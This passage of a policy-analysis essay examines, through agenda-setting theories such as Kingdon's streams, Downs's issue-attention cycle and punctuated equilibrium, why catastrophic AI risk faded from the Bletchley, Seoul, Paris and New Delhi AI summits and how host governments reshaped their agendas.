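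The case that company heads prompted the summit is stronger, because they had direct access to Sunak. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met him in Downing Street on 24 May, and the joint statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. The summit was announced two weeks later. But the meeting would also be expected if Sunak had already decided to make AI safety his subject and wanted the companies' cooperation. The companies had commercial reasons to help design the response, which justifies caution about their motives but doesn't show that they proposed a summit.

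Scientists probably did most to define the problem. But the extinction statement came only eight days before the announcement, and governments usually need longer to prepare a major initiative for a visit to Washington. The statement may therefore have strengthened a plan already under way. The earlier warnings from Bengio and Hinton are more likely to have prompted the plan.

There is less public evidence of the part officials played. The 2021 strategy and the April taskforce show that some people in government had been thinking about advanced models before the May publicity. Ritchie and colleagues give most weight to ChatGPT, which they say strengthened doubts about the light-touch approach. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies and advises on frontier AI, so they are not complete outsiders, but they don't claim credit for the summit.

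Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the summit alongside the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. All three followed ChatGPT, so some international response was likely even without Sunak, PauseAI or any one scientist. Britain's particular contribution was to build a meeting around frontier AI and catastrophic risk. The evidence points most strongly to Sunak and the small group around him as the source of that choice, acting on warnings that scientists and company heads had made respectable.

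### Two studies of AI on the political agenda

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) is one of the first detailed applications of the multiple streams framework to AI. Schiff examined 63 strategic documents that the US federal government published or collected between January 2016 and December 2020. He coded them for the problems they identified, the solutions they proposed, the way they framed AI, the events and statistics they cited, and the roles they gave to experts and the public. He could then compare general statements of concern with specific proposals in the same set of documents.

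Ethics appeared often in the general statements, but much less often in the proposals. Most of the events and statistics in the documents concerned the economy or competition with other countries. Privacy received more attention than inequality and human rights, which Schiff tentatively attributed to the belief that privacy has technical solutions. Inequality and human rights may have received less because responses to them would conflict with goals such as growth. Officials called for wide public participation almost everywhere, yet most of their concrete recommendations gave the work to experts from industry or government.

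The journal accepted the article on 8 December 2022, eight days after the release of ChatGPT, so the study describes the agenda just before the change. It cannot show why Britain held a summit, because it covers another country and an earlier period, and strategy documents do not reveal what leaders discussed in private. Its most useful finding for understanding Bletchley is that concern often stalls for lack of an acceptable proposal. Model testing allowed officials to treat a frightening question as a technical task, much as privacy had.

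In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) used methods that emphasise the role of ideas to study how the perceived crisis of late 2022 and early 2023 affected the British government's AI policy. She found that Britain changed course in response to that sense of crisis and to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She also argued that the ability to set the digital agenda is itself becoming a form of power.

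This independently supports the claim that the warnings mattered. An analysis of one country's policy can show that new language and new measures arrived together, and that officials cited the threat to justify the measures. It is less able to show what would have happened without the threat, or to separate Sunak's worry from his ambition. The British case also cannot explain why 27 other governments agreed to the declaration.

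### The objection that the theory fits any outcome

Multiple streams theory is easy to apply after the event. If Sunak had not called a summit, an analyst could have said that the politics stream was not ready or that no policy entrepreneur had appeared. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) attributes the theory's popularity to concepts flexible enough for almost any setting, but he also considers this flexibility a weakness. He argues that most scholars apply the theory superficially, without tying its metaphors to their evidence. Sorting the events of 2023 into three streams when the outcome is already known is open to this criticism.

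Defenders of the theory accept that researchers have often used it loosely, and they have tried to make it testable. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis reduce it to the core hypothesis that an agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready to be joined and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Researchers can check each condition separately if they decide in advance what counts as a window or as readiness.

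The reply is only partly convincing. Because the hypothesis is only about what is "more likely", a single summit can neither confirm nor refute it, and the series has included very few summits. But some patterns would contradict the theory, or at least be surprising if it were true, and two of its predictions apply directly to what happened after Bletchley.

The first prediction is that leaders will return to catastrophic AI risk only after an alarming event, a sharp change in some measure of danger, or a change in government or public mood, because windows open only in the problem and politics streams. Better tests and scientific reports should not be enough. Leaders should then adopt mostly proposals that specialists had already prepared. It would count against the theory if leaders returned to the risk in September 2026 without any such event or change beforehand, or if they adopted a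 set of proposals that nobody had suggested until the crisis.

The second prediction is that catastrophic risk will slip down a summit's agenda when no leader in the host government champions it, even if models are becoming more capable and workable proposals are available. A summit that kept the risk at its centre without such a champion would be evidence against this. Testing the prediction fairly means judging the host's commitment by what its leaders said and did before the summit, because judging it by the summit's declaration would be circular.

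## Why attention fades: Downs's issue-attention cycle applied to AI

Kingdon's theory is mainly about how a problem reaches leaders, while Downs was more interested in why people stop caring about one. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that Americans rarely concentrate on a domestic problem for long, even if it is serious and remains largely unsolved. Alarm about the environment had grown much faster than the damage to it, and he wanted to know how long the alarm would last.

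### The five stages

In the *pre-problem stage*, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are worried, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than when the public noticed them, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

*Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm* often follow a dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967. People become frightened of the problem but confident that society can soon fix it. Downs attributed this confidence partly to public pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.

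People then begin *realising the cost of significant progress*. A real solution would take a lot of money and sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit someone. Cars cause traffic jams and smog, for example, but millions of people value being able to drive.

The next stage is a *gradual decline of intense public interest*. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then, another issue has usually reached the alarm stage and draws attention away.

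In the *post-problem stage*, the issue receives less attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest". Organisations that governments set up during the surge usually survive, and Downs expected the issue to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered. It can also return as part of another problem that has become prominent.

### The three conditions, applied to AI

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. Those that do generally have three characteristics to some degree: only a minority suffers from the problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting or no longer is.

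The condition about suffering depends on people's daily experience. Most of the problems Downs listed affected less than 15% of the population, so the majority had nothing to remind them of those problems. Catastrophic AI risk met this condition in an extreme form, because in 2024 and 2025 nobody had yet suffered from an AI catastrophe. A catastrophe could harm most of the population, but people had no daily experience of that harm to remind them of the risk. Even poverty had millions of people with a personal reason to keep raising the subject, whereas the people drawing attention to catastrophic AI risk were researchers, campaigners and some officials.

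The condition about benefits fits AI best. The models that create the risk also earn money for companies, help users and offer governments the prospect of economic growth. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) expected the technology lobby's power and the Trump administration's attitude to push US policy towards faster development unless the public demanded otherwise. They want the public to make that demand, so they are not neutral, but the economic interests they describe are real.

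Some responses to the risk, however, require little sacrifice. Downs accepted that technology could sometimes remove a problem's bad effects without anyone giving up present benefits, apart from the money spent. The model testing and safety research supported at Bletchley Park reflected a similar hope. Limits on building or releasing models would take benefits away from someone. The risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul could have led to such limits, but the Paris statement did not include them. Downs would have expected governments to hesitate at this point, though the missing thresholds don't prove that the loss of benefits was the reason.

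It is harder to say whether catastrophic AI risk was exciting. Simonpoli's (2023) study guide to the theory quotes Downs's explanation that "news is consumed by much of the public as a form of entertainment". Nightly television coverage of riots kept racial inequality in the news, and interest fell when the riots stopped. Human extinction is a dramatic subject, but in 2024 and 2025 there was nothing to film, and the warnings were no longer new.

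Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The first explanation closely resembles Downs's remark about people who suppress threatening thoughts. The test is only indirect evidence about excitement, because a message can interest people without making them want to act.

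Simonpoli adds that it is easier to press for action on a problem if most people can blame a small group for it, as they can blame fossil fuel companies for climate change. Frontier AI also comes from a small group of companies, which should have helped keep the risk on the agenda, but governments treated those companies as partners at the summits.

### A harm that has not happened yet

Pollution and poverty were already hurting people when Downs wrote, and governments could measure both. Even if the public lost interest in smog, the smog remained and instruments could still record it. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. The evidence consists of tests, minor incidents and expert judgement, which leave room for disagreement about the size of the danger.

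Downs's stages work differently for frontier AI. He thought conditions had usually improved by the time the public noticed them, but AI models became more capable after the alarm of 2023, and the possible harm grew while leaders were turning to other subjects.

The third stage of Downs's cycle, when the public realizes how much money and sacrifice a solution would require, is also harder to get through for catastrophic AI risk. A city that pays for cleaner air can eventually see the result. But a government that slows down a risky AI project gives up its benefits immediately, and if this prevents a catastrophe, voters cannot distinguish the success from a false alarm because nothing happens in either case.

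Each year without a catastrophe also makes the original warnings look less credible. Two such years are some evidence against a prediction of immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence about the risk from models that do not exist yet, which was the main concern of many who gave the warnings.

### The summits on Downs's stages

| Stage | Closest period for AI | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
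| Pre-problem | About 2012 to early 2023 | Specialists were worried and politicians mostly set their arguments aside | The danger was smaller than it later became |
| Alarm and enthusiasm | March to November 2023 | Public warnings led quickly to a summit | Governments agreed to study the risk and did not claim they could soon solve it |
| Realising the cost | May 2024 to January 2025 | The promised thresholds did not appear | Ministers at Seoul gave the fullest account of loss of control in the series |
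| Declining interest | February 2025 to February 2026 | Risk and safety almost disappeared from the Paris statement and then vanished in New Delhi | Leaders turned to other aspects of AI, which itself remained prominent |
| Post-problem | From February 2026 | Several AI safety institutes still existed, some under new names | The subject returned to leaders within about seven months |

The stages occur in roughly the right order, but it is easy to divide three years into five periods in hindsight. The third stage is the least convincing because Downs described a gradual realisation among the public, while the summit texts show only that a piece of work was not completed.

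The decline also looks more abrupt than the one Downs described, since the summit texts lost most of their risk vocabulary between Seoul and Paris. It may have been less abrupt than it looks, because there were only four summits in a little over two years, each with a different host. With so few summits to compare, even a gradual loss of interest among officials would look like a sudden drop.

A larger difficulty is that Downs's theory is about competition between problems, such as poverty and pollution, and no new problem pushed AI aside. Leaders talked about AI more and more while their attention to catastrophic risk faded. At the summits, that risk competed with the other things governments wanted or feared from AI.

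### Did the public lose interest too?

People can worry about an issue without thinking about it often. The National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) credits Robert Cameron Mitchell, who studied public attitudes to the environment, with distinguishing salience from strength of concern. Salience is how much immediate personal interest people have in an issue, and Downs's cycle is mostly about this.

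Public concern about AI seems to have changed little while the summits moved away from risk. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and this share held steady. They also cite polls with different trends, including some in which concern about AI harms declined. The surveys asked different questions, so a modest rise or fall could go undetected.

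AI's salience among the public was low throughout. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to AI.

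These figures do not fit a straightforward application of Downs well. On these measures, public interest in catastrophic AI risk had never risen much, so it had little room to fall after 2023. The figures date from no later than November 2025, so they cover the Paris summit but not the New Delhi summit or the renewed attention to the subject in 2026.

News coverage surged after ChatGPT, but in a series of spikes rather than one long rise and fall. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Xian and colleagues, which found that spikes in English-language news about generative AI coincided with major technical advances and policy debates. Short spikes are consistent with Downs's view of the news as entertainment, but a series of them does not match his five-stage cycle.

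### Who was writing about the risk in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues also studied who was raising the subject in Sweden. They searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned artificial intelligence. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these 74 between them and recorded whether risk was part of each article's main argument.

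| Main argument | Articles |
|---|---|
| No risk | 32 |
| Short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition | 31 |
| Long-term risk, including threats to humanity's survival | 11 |

The number of Swedish opinion articles about AI rose sharply from January 2023. Most of the growth was in articles about short-term risk, though articles about long-term risk also increased. So even at the height of the publicity about extinction, writers were more likely to discuss present harms.

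University academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and authors from industry wrote the other three, two of them with academics. Politicians wrote none. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11. None of the computer scientists in the sample wrote about long-term risk, which is surprising because many prominent computer scientists had signed the international warnings. With so few articles, one additional author who wrote repeatedly could have changed this pattern.

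The study ends a week before the Bletchley summit, so it can show only the rise in attention. It is useful here mainly as evidence that a small group outside party politics had taken up the subject. Bruinsma and colleagues contrast this with earlier Swedish research on computers and robotics, in which voters tended to adopt the political parties' opinions.

Downs assumed that a bored public relieves politicians of the pressure to act. Politicians faced little such pressure over catastrophic AI risk, and officials wrote the summit texts before leaders arrived. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public does not consider an issue important, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. The decline in attention at the summits probably began with governments, for their own reasons. Officials may also tire of a subject or be discouraged by its cost, but a theory of their attention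 would need different evidence from Downs's theory of public attention.

### Tests of the cycle on other issues

Downs based his stages on observation and did not test them with data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) was one of the first systematic attempts to test them, using changes to US federal organisations as a measure of government attention. Peters and Hogwood used an official manual to identify 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982. They classified each as the creation, replacement or abolition of an organisation and compared policy areas decade by decade.

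Almost every area had at least one clear peak. The environment had the most concentrated peak, with 67% of its events in the 1970s and the rest in the 1960s. Agriculture was busiest in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s and welfare in the 1960s.

Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls in which Americans named the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade. In four others, including the environment, government activity peaked a decade later. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first. This is reasonable evidence that governments often follow public concern, though they sometimes move first.

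The study gives some support to Downs's claim about what remains after the peak. In the five areas it compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The study's table makes this finding less secure. It puts the peak for education, one of the five, in the 1970s, which leaves no later decade for comparison. Transportation activity rose only from about 20 events a decade to 22, and the final "decade" covers twelve and a half years.

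Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government has acted. If they realise it afterwards, organisations with staff and budgets already exist and can defend the issue. For AI, the organisation came early, because Britain had announced its AI safety institute before the Bletchley summit opened.

Decades are a coarse unit for studying public attention. All the AI summits so far would fit into one decade, and a single total for that decade would hide the rise, decline and return of attention.

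Opinion polls are a more direct test, and they support Downs quite well on his own example, the environment. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reports that pollution had largely disappeared from Americans' answers about the country's biggest problems by the late 1970s. Support for action lasted even as salience fell, with 47% still saying in 1977 that the country spent too little on the environment. In January 1996, 12% named air and water pollution among their greatest concerns, a figure typical of the 1990s, according to the institute's *Public opinion on the environment*.

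Climate change fits the cycle less easily. *Media attention for climate change around the world* compares newspapers in 27 countries from 1996 to 2010 and finds that coverage increased in all of them, though by very different amounts. *Media coverage of sustainable development issues* (Holt and Barkemeyer, 2012) examines 112 newspapers and also finds an upward trend. These results don't rule out cycles, because attention can rise and fall repeatedly while its average level increases. But coverage did not simply fade after one burst of alarm.

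Critics have also objected that Downs overlooked how one issue can increase attention to another and neglected the institutions that a surge of attention leaves behind. The second criticism is partly unfair, since he said such institutions "almost always persist", but he did not explain how they might change what happens the next time people become alarmed.

### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took up that question in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their theory describes long periods of stability broken by sudden change, and they called it punctuated equilibrium after an idea in evolutionary biology. Governments receive far more information than leaders can consider, so leaders deal with a few subjects at a time and leave the others to specialists.

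Specialists on a subject usually share a view of it, and policy changes in small steps as long as that view prevails. Baumgartner and Jones call it a "policy monopoly" when one group controls both how people understand a subject and who takes part in decisions about it. Other people tend to stay away because the subject seems technical, dull or already solved.

Such an arrangement can break down quickly. Critics may persuade people to see the subject differently, or take it to another body with the authority to act. Once some politicians become interested, others have more reason to join them, and attention can grow far faster than the problem itself. The resulting new rules or organisations become the basis of another stable period.

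This account suits the AI summits because it treats decision-makers' attention as the main constraint, so it does not require a public that is first excited and then bored. It can also explain why leaders' attention jumped and fell while AI models improved fairly steadily. After 2023, governments could hand frontier AI to their new institutes and discuss jobs or investment at the summits without deciding that the danger had passed.

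The comparison has limits. Baumgartner and Jones developed their theory from American policymaking, which they usually studied over decades. If the quiet period in the summit series began in Paris, it lasted about nineteen months, which is short for an equilibrium. AI safety specialists had not established a policy monopoly either, since they disagreed among themselves and had little control over the hosts' agendas.

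### What each theory expects after a decline

Downs expected attention to an issue to return from time to time, at a lower level than during its first surge. Neither he nor punctuated equilibrium theory gives a timetable, but the theory allows a second surge to be as large as the first or larger, particularly if people have come to see the problem differently or have taken it to a new venue. It also gives more reason to expect lasting policy changes afterwards.

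Attention to AI risk made a large return in 2026, at least in wording. The two autumn statements used risk vocabulary at rates similar to the Bletchley Declaration's, although only willing governments signed them.

The subject also came back through different venues, including the UN Security Council, and governments spoke more directly about keeping AI under human control after that year's incidents. Baumgartner and Jones would look for new venues and a changed view of the problem, so the evidence favours their account over the kind of faint recurrence Downs described.

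That judgement depends on only a few months of evidence, and Downs's theory allows for short revivals of interest. Punctuated equilibrium will be the better explanation if governments create an inspection body or adopt binding rules that outlast the publicity. If the promises of autumn 2026 produce neither, and the Geneva declaration in June 2027 again leaves out catastrophic risk, the renewed attention will look much more like one of those short revivals.

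## How each host country reshaped the agenda

Public concern about AI changed little while the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, so the host governments are a more likely explanation for the shift. Each host names the summit, sets its themes, chooses the guests, and prepares the first draft of the declaration. No founding document defines the purpose of the meetings, so a new host is free to change the subject. The result is agenda drift, in which the focus of a series of meetings changes gradually without anyone formally deciding to change it.

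Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that the series could lose its focus in this way. They observed that the emphasis of each meeting had "largely followed the host country's national priorities". They also recognized that governments accepted this because leaders have more reason to spend time on a summit they can fit to national interests, and because negotiators can use the event's prestige to obtain commitments from others. But this freedom also lets each host neglect work that earlier hosts started.

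### Seoul added two subjects

South Korea made the first change in May 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol used his opening speech to "expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity" (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). He argued that innovation would give the world economy a new source of growth and help with problems such as climate change, and that inclusivity would let people benefit from AI wherever they lived and whatever they earned. He still put safety first among the three goals and said that South Korea planned its own AI safety institute.

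South Korea also had national reasons. On the eve of the summit, Park Sang-wook, the president's science and technology chief, told reporters that leadership on digital rules would help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Safety and innovation were among the five principles of the government's 2023 "Digital Bill of Rights", so Yoon was partly proposing to other leaders a policy he already had.

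Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, which helped keep the original subject on the agenda. Sunak and Yoon presented the three goals together in a newspaper article, and CSIS noted that the organisers used the same invitation list as Bletchley Park. The leaders' session was called "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), some participants had to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley Park commitments. Britain, which had started the series, did not co-host the summits in Paris or New Delhi.

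The idea of risk was already broadening, however. A South Korean official quoted in *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable in Global South* (Son, 2024) called AI safety a matter of national security, but gave fake news made with deepfakes as the example.

### Paris made safety part of one theme in five

France had already agreed at Bletchley Park to host a later summit. In early 2024, President Macron chose Anne Bouverot as his special envoy to organise it. She was then co-chairing a government commission on AI, which delivered its report to Macron in March. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. It suggested that people were using those risks to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development in the hands of the mostly American companies that already dominated it.

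Bouverot explained the new name on a Washington AI Network podcast in July 2024. She said that talking about safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that after two summits the organisers wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted common standards and published test results instead of further voluntary commitments from companies. She also said that the conversation should not be only "for the happy few", and that countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia needed computing power, data and training. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives a less flattering interpretation of the name, that "action" meant adopting AI.

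She also argued that chatbots were not critical systems and that losing access to one would merely be "annoying", so governments should concentrate on particular uses, such as aviation. If danger depends on where people use a model, it makes sense to divide a summit into fields such as work and culture. But the Seoul ministers were worried about what a model could do in anyone's hands, or without anyone's permission, and that danger isn't confined to any one field.

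Only one of France's five themes, trust in AI, covered safety. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* devotes four pages to France's strengths in AI and one to the trust theme. On that page, the organisers promised work on cybersecurity and on "serious risks that could result from malicious use", and planned to take stock of companies' existing safety commitments. The theme also covered disinformation, ethics and discrimination. Misuse therefore stayed on the agenda, but the page does not mention loss of human control.

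France consulted widely, but within themes it had chosen. Its steering committee met five times and gave guidance to the working groups. More than 700 people joined those groups, which were led by the summit's own envoys.

France had not rejected the original subject outright. In May 2024 it issued a joint declaration with China that covered safety and existential risks (Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*). Neuillé interprets the wider agenda as a way for France to assert its independence from larger powers and bring in countries outside the competition between the United States and China. Macron's foreword to the press kit supports this interpretation, since he called the future of AI a question of "sovereignty and strategic independence".

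The French case supports the prediction from Kingdon's theory that catastrophic risk will slip down the agenda if nobody leading the host government champions it. The commission's report and Bouverot's interview both came at least six months before the summit, so they provide evidence of France's priorities apart from the final statement.

### New Delhi reorganised the agenda around access

India had co-chaired the Paris summit and its working group on global governance, so it already had experience of a broad agenda when it hosted its own summit. In a background note, IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, described a widening gap between the few countries and companies that control AI and everyone else. It also said AI could help developing countries skip stages of development that richer countries had gone through.

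The organisers set up seven working groups, which they called chakras. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists their subjects:

- skills and jobs
- inclusion
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency
- access to resources such as data and computing power
- economic development and social good

"Resilience" might suggest protection against disasters, but this group dealt mainly with energy use and sustainability.

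Safety kept its own group, but its meaning changed. The background note describes the problem as unequal access to tools for testing and auditing models and detecting bias, particularly in developing countries. It favors sharing these tools over "regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation". Better access would also help with catastrophic risk, since a government that cannot test a model has to rely on what others say about it. Yet the note does not mention weapons or loss of control. The Press Information Bureau's account of the safety theme included a proposed scheme to make AI affordable for informal workers, alongside plans for an Indian AI safety institute.

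A week before India's summit, Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, described three main goals, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He wanted to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a provider of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. He said the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and "the worst has not come true".

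Brazil and Japan co-chaired the safety group, which was to deliver a shared collection of tools for evaluating AI and a global governance framework. Few details of the framework were available. Singh also wanted AI companies to share data on how people used their models, so that governments could plan how to retrain workers. Neither he nor his colleagues proposed finishing the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

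### Why larger summits agree on less

Attendance grew from about 100 at Bletchley Park to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, but most of those counted in New Delhi were visitors who did not help negotiate the declaration. Paris probably drew well over the 1,000 people that Alanoca and Okolo mention, because the French organisers expected that many guests from companies and civil society, as well as delegations from almost 100 countries.

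A large audience affects a summit's programme. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, France presented its summit as AI's equivalent of the annual UN climate conferences, with side events for a wide range of interests. Artists, trade unions and start-ups each need a reason to attend, and a discussion of how models might evade human oversight doesn't give most of them one.

The number of governments at a summit affects its declaration more than the number of people attending. Each government decides for itself whether to sign, since there is no majority vote, and it can refuse over a single sentence. A host that wants many signatures therefore has an incentive to remove anything that would lose one, which leaves only text that no government strongly opposes.

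The chance that every government accepts a sentence falls quickly as the group grows. If each government independently has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of governments, or about 57% for 28 governments and 16% for 90. Allies often object together, which makes the real effect smaller, and an objection from Washington or Beijing carries more weight than most.

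The number of signatories cannot be the whole explanation. In Seoul, the ministers' statement had more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' declaration, yet it was much more specific about severe risks. The leaders may have wanted a shorter, more general text. The organisers in Paris and New Delhi had also chosen their themes long before they knew who would sign. The hosts' choices probably did more to change the subject, and the need for many signatures then made it harder to restore the old one.

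### The Oxford plan for a permanent core

After a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, Velasco and colleagues compared three possible scopes for the series in proposals for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The summits could deal only with the governance of advanced AI, as at Bletchley Park. They could also cover the benefits of advanced AI, as in Seoul, or include all AI issues, as in Paris. A narrow scope would allow concentrated work on risk but might seem too negative. The broadest would attract more countries but could draw the summits into disputes over issues such as social media.

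One proposal was to divide the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would be a permanent core in which the leading AI countries worked on the governance of advanced AI, possibly with the main companies as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover uses of AI in the public interest. The host would choose the subjects of Track 2, but the core countries would decide those of Track 1.

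| Question | Options compared | Recommendation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation, bidding, regional groups or joint hosts | Core countries bid, regions take turns, and the choice is final two years ahead | Bidding favours rich countries and can cause political tension |
| Who runs the secretariat? | The host, a lasting team that works with the host, or an independent body | A small lasting team that works with the host | It needs continuing funds and coordination |
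| Who takes part? | The host's guests, a fixed membership, a core with guests, or all countries | Two tracks, one with a core membership and one much wider | Countries outside the core may resent it |
| Who sets the agenda? | The host, parallel groups, three successive hosts or a steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, and a committee of core countries sets the Track 1 agenda | Large countries may dominate |
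| How often do they meet? | Yearly with continuing work, about every six months, or yearly with an interim meeting | A yearly summit with a technical meeting in between | Planning becomes more complicated |

The interim meeting would check progress on earlier promises. Nobody had that job when the thresholds promised in Seoul failed to appear. Joint planning by three hosts would have given weaker protection, because the three for the Paris summit would have been South Korea, France and India, which all wanted a broader agenda. A fixed mandate for Track 1 would have mattered more, because no host could have replaced the track's subject alone.

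The plan's weakest point is its membership. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU for the core, and none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Britain had invited Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to Bletchley Park, so the core would have been less representative than the first summit. Before the New Delhi summit, Velasco defended a small group by asking Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind in AI development. Her argument is realistic about what powerful states will share, but it gives other countries little reason to accept the result.

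Some of the people behind the plan had helped build the agenda it would protect. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main contributors, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, so he knew unusually well how the series worked and had a stake in its original purpose.

The memo acknowledges that permanent rules only work if governments want them, and that hosts may put less effort into a summit they cannot shape. No design can fully make up for a government's lack of interest in the subject.

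### Retreat or correction?

Critics saw the change as a retreat from the most serious danger just as it was growing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the absence of catastrophic risk from the Paris text "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The same article criticises the organisers for relegating an international scientific report on AI safety to a side event while promoting French start-ups. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam makes a similar complaint about New Delhi, where he counted around 150 academics and many hundreds of people from industry.

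Others welcomed the change. A commentary from eTrade for all called the Paris summit "not a step back but a leap forward" because leaders had turned from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. The summit did produce a call to avoid market concentration and a plan for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* criticized the original agenda more harshly, arguing that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, and that the vague term "AI safety" let them avoid choosing.

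The critics' best reply is that other forums already covered the newer subjects, such as jobs and development. RUSI noted that the Bletchley Park summit complemented work on a much wider range of AI issues at the UN, the OECD and the G20. After Seoul, Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute told Computer Weekly that the summits were the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. If they dropped the subject, no other meeting was ready to take it up.

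The defenders' best reply is that earlier international work on AI left out most countries. By the French organisers' count, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. A catastrophe could harm people in those 119 countries too, so their governments have a reasonable claim to help decide what to do about it. Some safety advocates accept this criticism. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the failure to include the Global South was "a flaw" in the history of AI safety.

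This is a good argument for inviting more countries, but it does not show that they should discuss something else. Researchers from several developing countries used the New Delhi summit to launch a Global South network on AI safety, so a summit can include more countries and keep its original subject. The French commission's argument about large companies has a similar gap, because the danger could be real even if those companies might benefit from strict rules.

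The wider agenda did not always serve the people its defenders spoke for, either. Alanoca and Okolo wanted more attention to AI's effects on society, but they saw the Paris and New Delhi summits as a move away from both governance and safety, towards innovation and national champions. They also reported that civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions in New Delhi on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended.

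Much of the dispute comes from confusing broadening an agenda with removing items from it. A summit broadens its agenda when it adds subjects while officials still have time, responsibility and a deadline for the original one, but if they lose these, it has removed the original subject, even if "safety" still appears in a heading. The Seoul summit broadened the agenda, and its ministers covered innovation, inclusion and severe risks in a single statement. The Paris summit kept some work on misuse but dropped loss of control and the thresholds. The New Delhi summit kept a safety group but gave it mostly different work.

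A broad summit can still be useful if it keeps the series going. An expert on international governance, quoted anonymously in Transformer, argued that governments would be "very grateful" for an existing forum if something bad happened towards the end of the decade. The alarm came sooner, in the summer of 2026, when the next summit was almost a year away. Leaders mostly raised the subject in other forums.

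## How governments' and companies' interests shifted after Seoul

Most international meetings with other hosts also dropped catastrophic risk, which suggests that the summits' hosts were not solely responsible for the shift away from it. At the G7 summit in Canada in June 2025, the leaders of seven rich democracies adopted a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety", as Kraus noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). Two years earlier, the G7 had started the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct covering tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Kraus found similar changes at NATO and at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Politics had changed in several of the countries that attend all these meetings, and those changes would have affected any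 host.

### A new government in Washington

Under President Biden, the United States had helped build the safety agenda. According to Kraus, Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading AI companies had made to the White House. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and sent his vice president to speak there.

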